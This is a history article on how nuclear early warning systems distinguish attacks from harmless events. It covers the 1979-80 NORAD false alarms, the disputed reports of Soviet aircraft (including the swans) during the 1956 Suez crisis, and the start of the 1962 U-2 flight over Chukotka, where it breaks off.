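# Harmless events mistaken for nuclear attack: the historical cases and whether an AI could stage one

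## How warning systems tell an attack from a harmless event

Nuclear-armed states watch constantly for attack. The larger ones rely on an early warning system, meaning the radars, satellites, communications and crews that detect a missile or bomber attack and report it to leaders. A long-range missile travels between continents in about half an hour, so crews have minutes to work out what a signal means, and leaders have minutes to decide how to respond.

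A false alarm is a report of attack when none is under way, whatever the cause. Broken equipment has produced several. Others began with something real but harmless, such as birds on a radar screen or a rocket carrying scientific instruments. For a while, trained people thought these events might be the start of a war.

### From launch to decision

If Russia launched a missile at the United States from a silo, American satellites would be the first to detect it, by the heat of its exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that this would happen about a minute into a flight of 25 to 30 minutes, because the satellites cannot detect the plume until the missile has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. Ground stations would turn the signal into a report and send it to the command posts. The most important of these for warning belongs to NORAD, the joint American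 and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. Others are in the Pentagon and at the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska.

The northern radars should pick up a land-based missile several minutes after the satellites do, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater's report on their investigation of a run of false alarms. The delay may be longer. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives the same radar network about 15 minutes of warning in the early 1960s, compared with 25 to 30 minutes for the later satellites. Those figures put the first radar contact closer to the middle of the flight.

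Estimates of how much of this time is left for the president differ, partly because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who allow less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, counts only the time for weighing alternatives after crews have established that an attack is real, while leaving enough time to launch the missiles, and estimates two or three minutes at best. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019) with other documents on the history of launch policy, gave about seven minutes from the president's decision until American land-based missiles reached high altitude.

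A submarine attack can leave less warning time because submarines can fire from much closer to their targets. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to report a submarine missile launch off the coast of Oregon. The report was false. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

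If a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, the president has roughly zero to four minutes to decide whether to launch. The satellite report and a first check take two minutes, radar confirmation takes another three to seven, depending on the missile's path, and carrying out a launch order takes at least three. Russia's position was worse when Forden and colleagues examined it in 2000. They estimated that a missile from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after the first radar contact, and that one from the Pacific could arrive without warning through a gap in the radar coverage.

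### What the sensors measure

Infrared satellites detect missiles by the contrast between rocket exhaust and the background. The exhaust consists largely of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb light at those wavelengths, so most of the sunlight reflected there by low cloud or the sea never reaches orbit, while the plume stands out once it clears the thick air. Cold War American satellites also checked for movement. Each one spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of some 6,000 detectors across the face of the Earth. Analysts' software compared each patch of ground, about a kilometre across, with the same patch ten seconds earlier and later, to distinguish missiles, which had usually moved in that time, from bright clouds, which mostly hadn't.

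Some false signals get through anyway. Operators could reduce the sensitivity, but then they might miss a real launch. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem. Thirty years later, in a 2011 instruction, Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, conceded that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", according to the released text analyzed in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*.

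Radar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance to an object, while the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. Repeated measurements give its speed and heading. After the rocket motor stops, gravity is almost the only force acting on the object until it re-enters the atmosphere, so its position and velocity at a single moment determine the rest of its path, including where it will land. Crews care most about this predicted impact point.

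The catch is that the prediction is only good after the motor stops. For a short flight, ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, the distance an object travels is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed when the motor cuts out, θ is the angle of its climb and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 3 kilometres per second and a climb of 45 degrees, R comes to about 920 kilometres. At 4 kilometres per second it is about 1,630. So one more kilometre per second, which a burning motor can add very quickly, moves the predicted impact point by some 700 kilometres. Angle matters as much. An object that leaves at the same 3 kilometres per second but climbs at 85 degrees comes down only about 160 kilometres away.

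A sounding rocket, which carries research instruments to high altitude and falls back without entering orbit, can look like a weapon early in its flight. In its first minutes it climbs fast, drops its spent stages and throws off its nosecone, as a missile does. A radar with coarse resolution may show the crew little more than altitude and speed. Forden and colleagues examined one such case in detail, the Norwegian research rocket of January 1995, which resembled an American submarine missile on Russian radar. The difference shows up later, when the motor has burned out and the track curves down towards empty sea. A crew with only ten minutes may not be able to wait that long, which is the practical reason for telling other states about a launch in advance.

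### Two kinds of sensor

American crews normally follow a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, should confirm an attack. Hart and Goldwater described the rule as a fundamental design feature of the warning system, and the 2011 instruction that Hayes examined still relied on it.

Warning systems use both infrared detectors and radar because an event that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a missile's plume to an infrared detector, but it gives no radar echo. The Moon does return an echo, as a new American radar in Greenland showed in 1960, but it has no rocket exhaust for an infrared detector to pick up. For both sensors to falsely indicate the same attack, two unrelated errors would have to occur within minutes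 of each other and match on where the missiles came from and where they were going, which is very unlikely in any given week.

But the rule only protects against things that are not rockets. A research rocket has a hot plume and a solid body, so both kinds of sensor can report it correctly. Confirmation then establishes that something took off, and the crew still has to judge whose it is, where it is going and why anybody would start a war with just one. In the 12-minute example above, waiting for radar to confirm the launch could also use up all the time the president had.

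### Firing on warning, or waiting

Telling an attack from a harmless event is more pressing because leaders may launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. American officials usually call this "launch under attack". Some writers use that phrase only for a launch after both kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack, and use "launch on warning" for a quicker response to one kind.

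The argument for launching on warning is that silos don't move, so an enemy who knows where they are might hope to destroy the missiles inside before they could fly. The threat to launch them first removes that hope. The National Security Archive traces the idea to at least 1968, when a Strategic Air Command history suggested that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, and finds it written into American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. But a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back, and Lewis stresses that a president who launched on a false alarm could not countermand the order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, argued that adopting the option weakened an older safeguard, which was to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

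The alternative is to ride out the attack and answer only after warheads explode. False alarms are then much less dangerous, because a research rocket produces no nuclear detonation and the United States has satellite sensors that would detect one. The policy requires that enough weapons survive the first strike, along with someone who has the authority to use them. For the United States, submarines at sea make it believable that enough weapons would survive, but protecting the command system is harder. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network early in an attack, so leaders might have full use of it only briefly.

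### Warning systems and launch policy today

The United States still keeps the option of launching nuclear missiles before an incoming attack hits, but the president doesn't have to use it. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the current sensors as infrared satellites in geostationary orbit, early warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and another radar at sea. These feed a command structure that some estimate has 250 separate systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

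Hayes notes that American strategic warning, the kind that reaches the president, has to be "unambiguous". Warning for forces in a region, where missiles may arrive within a few minutes, puts speed first and knowingly accepts more false reports. To prevent slips, regional operators normally have to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis or war. Both systems use the same satellites, and Hayes worries that a regional mistake could now quickly reach the national level. The rules described here come from a 2011 instruction that may no longer be in force.

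Russia has rebuilt much of what Forden and colleagues found broken in 2000. It began launching a new generation of warning satellites in 2015 and has put up new radars around its borders, though it does not publish how many of the satellites work. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for it or its allies, or that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and crossed its border. The doctrine does not commit Russia to firing at the first report. Russian experts told Forden and colleagues that the doctrine at the time required a massive attack before Russia would launch, while some Western analysts suspected a lower threshold.

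China has moved in the same direction. For decades it relied on a small force meant to survive a strike and retaliate later. The US Defense Department now reports that China is building infrared satellites and large radars to support what it calls an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China maintains that it would never use nuclear weapons first. That pledge is compatible with launch on warning if Chinese leaders count incoming missiles as first use by another country, but then a false warning could lead China to strike first while believing it was keeping its pledge. Outsiders know much less about how Chinese crews would check a warning than about how American crews do.

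### The American ladder of conferences

Most of what the public knows about the daily handling of ambiguous signals comes from the United States around 1980. When a sensor reported something odd, duty officers at the command posts joined a telephone conference to assess it. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers and ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat. If the commander thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one by the time the senators reported.

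Conferences at the lowest level were frequent. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. For all of 1980, NORAD counted 3,815 routine conferences and 149 on possible threats, or nearly eleven conferences a day.

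Two other published counts are easy to confuse with these. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, gives 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year for 1979 and 1980. These were mostly routine meetings, with fewer than 100 a year judged potentially threatening. Both figures fit 1979 but are too low for 1980. Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, writes of "some fifteen hundred false alarms" from 1979 through 1982 but does not define a false alarm. His number matches neither of NORAD's totals for those four years, which are 11,926 routine conferences and 631 on possible threats. It is close to the routine total for 1979 alone, so a one-year figure may have been applied to all four years by mistake. Either way, it does not mean that Americans thought missiles were coming on 1,500 occasions.

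The second level is the better measure of real alarm. Officers reached it four times in 1979 and 1980. The count matters partly because reaching that level had physical consequences. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. Separately, bomber crews had started their engines before any conference met. Hart and Goldwater thought the people in the system had performed well and that the country was in no way close to nuclear war. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig objects that crews with satellite and radar data showing no attack still gave a good deal of weight to a screen of random numbers. The timeline lends his view some support, since more than half an hour passed between the first false display and the end of the bomber alert.

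### What counts as a benign third-party event

A benign third-party event is a real, harmless event, caused by nature or by someone outside the dispute, that warning crews or leaders could mistake for an attack. This definition excludes a great deal, as the four threat assessment conferences show.

| Date | What set off the conference | Real and harmless? | From outside the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
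| 3 October 1979 | Radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit | Yes | Depends on whose rocket it was |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live system | No, nothing was there | No |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training, and one briefly produced an unusual forecast of where it might land | Yes | No, the Soviet Union was the adversary |
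| 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed | No, nothing was there | No |

Faults inside the warning system caused the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms. According to the National Security Archive, the 1979 alarm occurred when software simulating a Soviet attack, then in use to test NORAD's computers, crossed into the live display in a way that engineers could never reproduce. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in messages from NORAD to the other command posts, so screens showed 2 missiles, then 200.

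Checking the sensors directly ended both alarms, because they had detected nothing. That check doesn't help when the sensors have detected a real object. In October 1979, the Oregon radar picked up a falling rocket body, which was mistaken for a missile on its way to a target. Hart and Goldwater did not record who had launched it. If it came from a third country's satellite launch, the episode is a clear benign third-party event. If it was Soviet, the label is arguable, since the adversary put the rocket body in orbit but atmospheric drag brought it down at a time and place that nobody chose.

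Aircraft raise the same difficulty. A reconnaissance plane that strays over the other side's territory is real, and its pilot may intend no attack. But because the plane belongs to one of the parties, the other side has good reason to ask why it is there.

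## False reports of Soviet aircraft during the 1956 Suez crisis

In 1956 there were no warning satellites, and the Soviet nuclear threat came almost entirely from aircraft. Western governments learned of Soviet moves from radar, intercepted radio traffic, military attachés and telephone calls from allies. In the first half of November, with British and French troops in Egypt, they received a series of reports that Soviet forces were moving into the Middle East, most of which were wrong. The episode is now a standard example of how harmless events might start a nuclear war. Its best-known detail, that a flock of swans was mistaken for a formation of jets, has the weakest support.

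### The invasion and the Soviet notes

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, took over the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain and France wanted the canal back and secretly agreed with Israel to attack. Israeli troops crossed into Egypt on 29 October, British and French bombers attacked on 31 October, and paratroops landed outside Port Said on 5 November. The United States opposed the attack and pressed for a ceasefire at the United Nations. The Soviet army had attacked Budapest on 4 November to put down the Hungarian uprising, so the US government had two crises to follow at once.

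On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent notes to the three invaders. He asked Britain and France what position they would be in if stronger states attacked them with rockets, and said his government was determined to crush the aggressors. He also proposed to President Eisenhower that Soviet and American forces stop the fighting together, but Eisenhower refused. According to the CIA's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1956), word of the notes came too late for that afternoon's meeting of the committee that watched for signs of war, so the heads of US intelligence held a special meeting.

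The CIA's analysts doubted the rocket threat. They estimated that the new Soviet missile had a range of 800 nautical miles, according to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), a history of American nuclear forces in the crisis. At that range, it could reach Britain or France only from launch sites in eastern Europe. Eisenhower worried more about the leaders who had sent the notes. He told advisers that the Soviets were "scared and furious", and that nothing was more dangerous than a dictatorship in that state. So even before any new report came in, an attack seemed more likely than usual.

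### Bracken's four reports

The familiar account comes from Bracken, who says that four reports reached Western headquarters on the night of 5 November, a few hours after Bulganin's proposal reached the White House, and that all four had harmless explanations.

| Report | Bracken's explanation |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert | A flock of swans on a radar screen |
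| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| Someone had shot down a British Canberra bomber over Syria | The Canberra had a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

Bracken writes that the Canberra report suggested Soviet involvement because only Soviet MiGs could catch such a high-flying aircraft. The fleet mattered because the Soviet navy had been trapped in the Black Sea in both world wars and would want to get out before another one. Bracken adds that General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared the events "might trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. More broadly, he argues that reports arriving together seem to confirm one another.

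Bracken gives no source for Goodpaster's remark and himself qualifies it with "reportedly". Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, was well placed to make it. He drafted the official record of the president's meetings at five that afternoon and at 8:37 the next morning, according to the State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*, the published collection of documents for those two days.

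### Checking the reports against the files

Hill (1974) had much better material for *Suez Crisis, 1956*. She wrote it for the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute that worked for the US Navy, and believed it was the first study to use the complete classified records of the State and Defense Departments.

In Hill's account, reports of Soviet military movements began arriving on the afternoon of 6 November and continued for more than a week, rather than all coming in on a single night. The message about warships at the Turkish straits dates from the 7th, and the naval message about the Canberra from the 8th. (Hill puts the warships under 4 November in one passage, but the message she cites is from the 7th.) Reports spread over three days can still reinforce one another, but they leave more time to check.

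On 6 November, the American naval commander for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean sent a cable asking for the "times, types and especially direction" of jets over Turkey, which the British government had heard about by telephone from Ankara. According to his cable, the RAF was on alert, but Bracken writes that it was the Turkish air force.

According to Hill, Soviet planes did cross Turkey, carrying Syria's president, Shukri al-Kuwatly, and his party home from a short trip to the Soviet Union. Bracken uses that journey to explain only the reported MiGs over Syria and attributes the reported jets over Turkey to swans, whereas Hill's explanation accounts for the aircraft over both countries without the swans.

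The British Foreign Office took a third view, finding "no reliable evidence" for any of the rumours of Soviet intervention. In a mid-November memorandum, which Hill quotes in full, it reviewed each rumour: aircraft arriving in Syria, unidentified aircraft over eastern Turkey, and requests to pass warships through the Dardanelles and to stage transport planes through Greece.

Hill gives no footnote for her explanation, so it is also open to doubt. Kuwatly's trip did take place. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 305th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), CIA director Allen Dulles mentioned it to Eisenhower's National Security Council at the end of the month and added that Kuwatly had used the visit to ask for more Soviet weapons. The flight home was harmless, but it was reasonable for an analyst to take an interest in it.

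Hill's day-by-day narrative records nothing near the reported hundred MiGs over Syria. The most she records is a report on 8 November of four Soviet jets on the airfield at Aleppo, along with Soviet personnel said to be training the Syrian air force. Syria itself had only one squadron of jets, British-built Meteors, according to ACIG, an air-warfare history site.

Some MiGs may well have been in Syria. Egypt had flown part of its air force to friendly Arab states to save it from British and French bombs, and the Foreign Office thought this might explain some of the rumours. An American intelligence bulletin of 7 November also placed relocated Egyptian MiG-15s in Syria. If the bulletin was right, an observer could have correctly identified a Soviet-made fighter on a Syrian runway but wrongly assumed that it belonged to the Soviet Union.

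Bracken is mistaken about the Canberra. Syrian Meteors intercepted and shot down the RAF aircraft on a reconnaissance flight from Iraq to Cyprus. Maloney found this account in a history of the air war, and Hill had said much the same in 1974.

The reported altitude misled people at the time. The first naval report put the shootdown at 45,000 feet, where a Meteor would have been an unlikely attacker and a MiG flown by a Soviet "volunteer" a likely one. Hill gives the true figure as 4,500 feet. The report was therefore right that an aircraft had been shot down, but wrong about the detail that suggested Soviet involvement. Although the event wasn't the start of a Soviet intervention, it wasn't benign either, since one country's pilots had attacked another's aircraft.

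On 7 November, Washington received a report that the Soviet Union had asked to send six warships out of the Black Sea, including a cruiser and at least three destroyers. The next day it heard that a submarine and four destroyers were coming through the Dardanelles. The rumour was easy to check because the Montreux Convention required the Soviet Union to notify Turkey before sending warships through. The Turks denied that there had been any request, and American intelligence passed on the denial by 10 November.

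Hill attributes the ship movements inside the Black Sea to the yearly celebrations of the October Revolution on 7 November. That fits loosely with Bracken's account of a long-scheduled exercise, but no fleet seems to have gone through the straits.

### The swans

No known source for the swans predates Bracken. He wrote about them in the 1980s and names no radar station, document or witness. Hill, who had the classified files and wrote years before him, explains the Turkish report without mentioning birds. The Foreign Office doesn't mention any either, although the British government took the original call from Ankara.

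The speed of swans is also a reason to doubt that they were mistaken for jets on radar. Swans usually fly at well under 100 kilometres an hour, perhaps a tenth of the speed of a jet of the period. Anyone who timed the echoes for a minute or two should have noticed that they were too slow to be jets. A tired crew with a poor radar set might not have timed them, but then the crew would have reported only "aircraft", and some further mistake would be needed to explain why they were described as jets.

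Bird stories were common in those years. Bracken's essay opens with another one, about Canadian geese that the Arctic radar line supposedly mistook for Soviet bombers, which he describes as part of the lore of the nuclear age. The swan claim rests on one unsourced sentence, and the best documentary study of the crisis gives a different explanation. A Turkish radar operator may still have reported swans that week, and somebody may later have told Bracken about it.

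The United States and Canada only set up NORAD in 1957, so it can't have received the reports, although retellings often say it did. The American air defence headquarters in November 1956 was the Continental Air Defense Command. Bracken avoids this mistake and says the flash message went to the US military command in Europe.

### What Eisenhower checked

Early on 6 November, Eisenhower ordered flights over Syria and Israel by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to check the reports of Soviet aircraft in Syria. He probably gave the order at a conference that the State Department's list of documents places at 8:37 that morning. According to *The Suez Crisis* (1988), a formerly secret history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the flights had confirmed by noon that there were no Soviet fighters in Syria.

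The check was quick and sensible, and it answered his question. But it could not show whether aircraft would land in Syria the next day, and the rumours continued. On 7 November the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told Eisenhower he had information that "two unmistakably Russian planes" had attacked British air facilities.

That claim isn't on Bracken's list, though it was probably the most dangerous of the reports. Maloney connects it with the loss of the Canberra and with a large unidentified jet that British air defences had picked up over Cyprus. The jet remains unexplained. American U-2s were flying in the area to look for Soviet planes, but the historian of the air war whom Maloney follows discounts the idea that the British had detected a U-2.

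On 5 November, a senior State Department official told the French ambassador that "NATO obligations would come into play" if the Soviets intervened against British and French troops, according to a record of the conversation quoted by Hill.

The false reports could also have loosened the controls on American nuclear weapons. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept custody of the cores that the bombs needed to produce a nuclear explosion. Maloney writes that under an agreement Eisenhower approved that year, the commission could hand weapons to the military without further authority if a senior commander declared a "defense emergency". One ground for declaring it was a confirmed major attack by the Soviet bloc on American or allied forces overseas.

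Two planes would hardly count as a major attack, nobody confirmed that they existed, and handing over weapons falls far short of using them. Still, this case shows more specifically how a false report could lead towards nuclear use than does the general fear that Bracken attributes to Goodpaster.

Eden also had a reason to emphasize the Soviet threat. He had just accepted a ceasefire under heavy American pressure, and the threat was his best argument for regaining American support. Eisenhower seems to have been somewhat wary of such messages. In a call on 13 November, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956), he described "alarming messages" from Britain and France, all based on the theory that Russia was moving in, and proposed to respond by offering Arab governments economic and cultural help.

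### The readiness measures of 6 November

At 12:33 p.m. on 6 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff brought Eisenhower a set of proposals for improving the readiness of American forces. There were 13 of them, by Maloney's count. They included:

- a higher state of alert for the Continental Air Defense Command
- two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons sent into the mid-Atlantic, and two more carriers to reinforce the Pacific
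- anti-submarine forces and reconnaissance submarines sent to sea
- an air task force at Adana in Turkey
- aerial tankers moved to the forward bases of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force

Eisenhower approved everything except moving the tankers forward. The B-47, Strategic Air Command's main bomber, needed refuelling in the air to reach Soviet targets from the United States, so moving the tankers would have looked like preparation for a strike. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the command, had asked to disperse them on 31 October, before Bulganin's threats, and the air force chief of staff had refused.

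Maloney thinks Eisenhower was holding the bomber force back as an option for later. He may have been, but nobody has found a record of his reasons, and the State Department editors could not locate any memorandum of the meeting in the Eisenhower Library.

The timing suggests that the false reports had a limited effect on the American measures. The British call from Ankara is marked 1:30 p.m. Greenwich time, or 8:30 a.m. in Washington. The American naval commander's request for details went out at 11:24 a.m. Washington time, about an hour before the meeting, so the chiefs could have heard about the jets over Turkey. But a list of 13 measures on several oceans probably took more than an hour to draw up. And if the U-2 results were in by noon in Washington, Eisenhower approved the measures after learning that the Soviet fighters weren't in Syria.

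The message that the chiefs then sent to their commanders supports the same conclusion. In it, they gave Bulganin's notes as the reason for special vigilance, took the notes to indicate "at a minimum a very disturbed situation in Moscow", and said that this was not a general alert. On 7 November the air force chief of staff warned his commander in Europe to be extremely careful with readiness measures, to avoid unduly alarming other governments.

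The largest package of measures in the crisis was therefore mainly a response to a written threat from the Soviet government rather than to a radar error. The threat may have been a bluff, and NSA's historian thought the administration had reason at the time to believe it was.

### The naval alert of 8 November

The case that false reports drove the navy's actions is much stronger. Hill argues that the crisis was still getting worse for American forces when the ceasefire took effect at midnight on 6 November, although most of the world thought it was ending. On 7 November a task force with two carriers sailed into the Atlantic. The chief of naval operations, Admiral Arleigh Burke, ordered submarines out to watch for Soviet ships and told the fleets to stay ready to carry out emergency war plans.

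On 8 November the navy received reports of the Canberra, the four jets at Aleppo, and the Soviet submarine and destroyers in the Turkish straits. It also heard of a Polish submarine heading for the Mediterranean, and of 280,000 "volunteers" that China said it had ready for Egypt. Ships in the Middle East received orders to counterattack with "every available means" if a contact attacked them. Later that day all American fleets went on wartime alert.

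One false report can be linked almost directly to a movement of forces. A Syrian pilot in a British-built fighter shot down the British Canberra at low altitude, and within about two days this had helped to move the Sixth Fleet, the main American fleet in the Mediterranean, to waters southwest of Crete, where it would be better placed for a general emergency. Hill cites a naval message of 8 November for the conclusion that the loss of the Canberra tended to confirm that Syria had MiGs, probably with volunteer pilots, and she cites a message with the same number for the fleet's move.

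Even so, other events added to the alarm. China did make its announcement, and the Soviet Union had begun recruiting volunteers the day before. The order to counterattack cites unfriendly submarines as the reason and doesn't mention aircraft from Syria. American and allied ships kept making submarine contacts in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean that month. Some may have been Soviet submarines and others may have been false contacts, but the sources don't show how many there were of each.

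Hill believes that the United States came closer to war with the Soviet Union during Suez than at any time since 1945. But on the afternoon of 6 November, after the report about Turkey, Burke told his commanders that the Soviets would "almost certainly not" attack Britain or France themselves. He thought they might make small attacks on British and French forces in the eastern Mediterranean, and would probably send volunteers. He put the fleet on a war footing two days later, but the files contain no sign that he ever concluded war was likely. The Sixth Fleet stayed on 24-hour alert until 13 December.

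### Strategic Air Command and Operation Road Block

On 14 November the Joint Chiefs, with the approval of the secretary of defense, put Strategic Air Command on increased readiness and finally sent tankers to Labrador, Newfoundland and Greenland. The date is odd if rumours about Syria were the cause. Hill thinks the Soviet threat was fading by then, and the American embassy in London sent the Foreign Office's sceptical memorandum to Washington the next day.

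Operation Road Block began on 29 November and sent 72 B-47 bombers north. Maloney writes in his introduction that all 72 were loaded with nuclear weapons, but in his detailed reconstruction the wing from New Hampshire flew without weapons. The other wing, from Louisiana, carried bombs, and Maloney concludes that the thermonuclear ones had no cores and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion. A few smaller atomic bombs may have been complete.

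The Louisiana wing refuelled over the Atlantic and again near Greenland, flew towards the Arctic Circle, then turned southwest over Canada and made practice bomb runs on American cities or bases. One aircraft crashed in Ontario, killing three of its four crew.

Maloney reads Road Block as a deliberate signal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and as a response to a flight of Soviet bombers over the Arctic on 19 and 20 November. But by his own account, the air force asked the State Department to arrange Canadian permission on 8 November, eleven days before the Soviet bombers flew, and it kept to the planning dates it gave then. The Soviet flight may have made Washington more eager to go ahead, but it can't have been the reason for the plan.

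The evidence for a signal is also circumstantial in other ways. The exercise had ordinary uses, such as showing crews how a B-47 handled with a heavy bomb aboard, and it exposed faults in the loading procedure at the Louisiana base. No surviving document shows Eisenhower ordering it, though Maloney makes a reasonable case that he must have known. No Soviet record has turned up showing that Khrushchev got the message. Maloney points out that there were no more such Soviet flights in December or January, which is suggestive, but British and French troops were also leaving Egypt by then.

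Whatever Road Block's purpose, its only connection to the jets over Turkey or the Canberra is that the air force asked for Canadian clearance on the day of the naval alert. An even larger exercise, with 180 bombers, was due in January, but the Americans cancelled it after the Joint Chiefs returned Strategic Air Command to normal readiness on 8 December.

### What the Soviet Union was really doing

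In November, American listening posts and analysts also reported much Soviet activity that nobody has since explained as a mistake. On 10 November they noted 25 transport aircraft moving from beyond the Urals to a base in Ukraine that served Soviet airborne troops. On the 17th the Soviet Union tested a 900-kiloton thermonuclear weapon, outside its usual testing season. Two days later, on the Arctic flight, more than 20 aircraft flew from Moscow towards the far north and disappeared from the Soviet tracking network beyond the 80th parallel. Long-range bombers had flown there singly since March, but never before in a large group. Soviet soldiers also held up Allied military trains travelling to and from Berlin.

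These events fit what Strategic Air Command did in the second half of November better than the rumours do, although the order of 14 November came before most of them. Some may have had nothing to do with Suez. Khrushchev had talked about the nuclear test in October, and the transport aircraft might have been meant for Hungary.

The false reports were often related to something true. Syria did ask the Soviet Union to station forces on its territory in 1956, a request that *Two Squadrons and their Pilots* (Even, 2016) examines. The Foreign Office found no evidence that Moscow had applied to send transport planes through Greece, but a Greek diplomat told the American ambassador in Moscow that Bulganin and Khrushchev had said in front of visiting Greek mayors that they intended to ask. Soviet leaders were spreading the idea of intervention themselves, which took them very little effort. The Foreign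 Office suspected this, and remarked that rumours of Soviet aid might be more effective than actual shipments.

Hill accounts for the Canberra, the president's plane and the Black Sea ships, but writes that Soviet troop movements in the Caucasus, along with other signs of a general war alert, "could not be explained away". She doesn't say what they were for.

American intelligence also missed a Soviet force larger than any it had imagined in Syria. According to Maloney, who relies on histories of Soviet aviation written after the Cold War, a division of Tu-16 jet bombers in Ukraine was on ground alert with nuclear weapons while the CIA was writing its estimates of Bulganin's threat. Those estimates focused on the missiles and played down the bombers.

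## The U-2 that strayed over Chukotka on 27 October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet radar crews detected an American military aircraft flying into the far northeast of the Soviet Union. They were right about what was in the air, unlike most of the alarming reports in the Suez crisis. The aircraft was an unarmed U-2, badly lost on its way home from the Arctic. Strategic Air Command was already at DEFCON 2, on an American scale of military readiness that runs from 5 in normal times to 1 at the highest.

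Dobbs (2008), a Washington Post reporter, pieced together most of the published account from the pilot's unpublished journals, interviews with U-2 pilots and Strategic Air Command staff, and a handful of documents, including two charts of the plane's route that officials may have declassified by mistake. The official history of the pilot's unit called the flight "100 percent successful". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, demanded a full report on the flight, but the Air Force had still not released one when Dobbs wrote.

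### A sampling flight to the North Pole

The United States and the Soviet Union were both testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that month. The Soviet tests were at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and the wind carried some of the debris towards the pole. U-2s from Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks in Alaska, flew north to collect it on filter paper. They had already made 42 flights that month, only six of which found anything radioactive, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, an excerpt from a book by David Ramseur. Nobody at Strategic Air Command seems to have considered suspending the flights during the crisis.

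Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska at midnight local time, or 4 a.m. in Washington (all later times are Washington times). He was due back in just under eight hours. After an hour he passed the last radio beacon, on an island off Alaska's north coast, where the crew of a rescue plane promised to "keep a light on in the window". From there he had to navigate by the stars.

A compass was little help so far north. Its needle turns in response to the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field, and near the magnetic pole the field points almost straight down. If B is the strength of the field and I is the angle at which it dips below the horizontal, the horizontal part is

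H = B cos I

At a dip of 60 degrees, H is half of B. At 88 degrees it is about 3.5 percent of B, and friction or the movement of the aircraft can easily overwhelm it. In 1962 the north magnetic pole also lay among the islands of Arctic Canada, so even a perfect compass at the geographic North Pole would have pointed towards Canada.

Before the flight, navigators had charted where the bright stars should appear at each stage of the route. Halfway to the pole, Arcturus should have been to the right of the plane's nose, the North Star almost overhead and Orion behind. Maultsby could measure the stars' positions with a sextant and correct his course if they didn't match the chart. But he had flown into the northern lights, and the moving streaks of colour made it hard to tell one star from another. He thought his last few fixes "highly suspect" but kept going.

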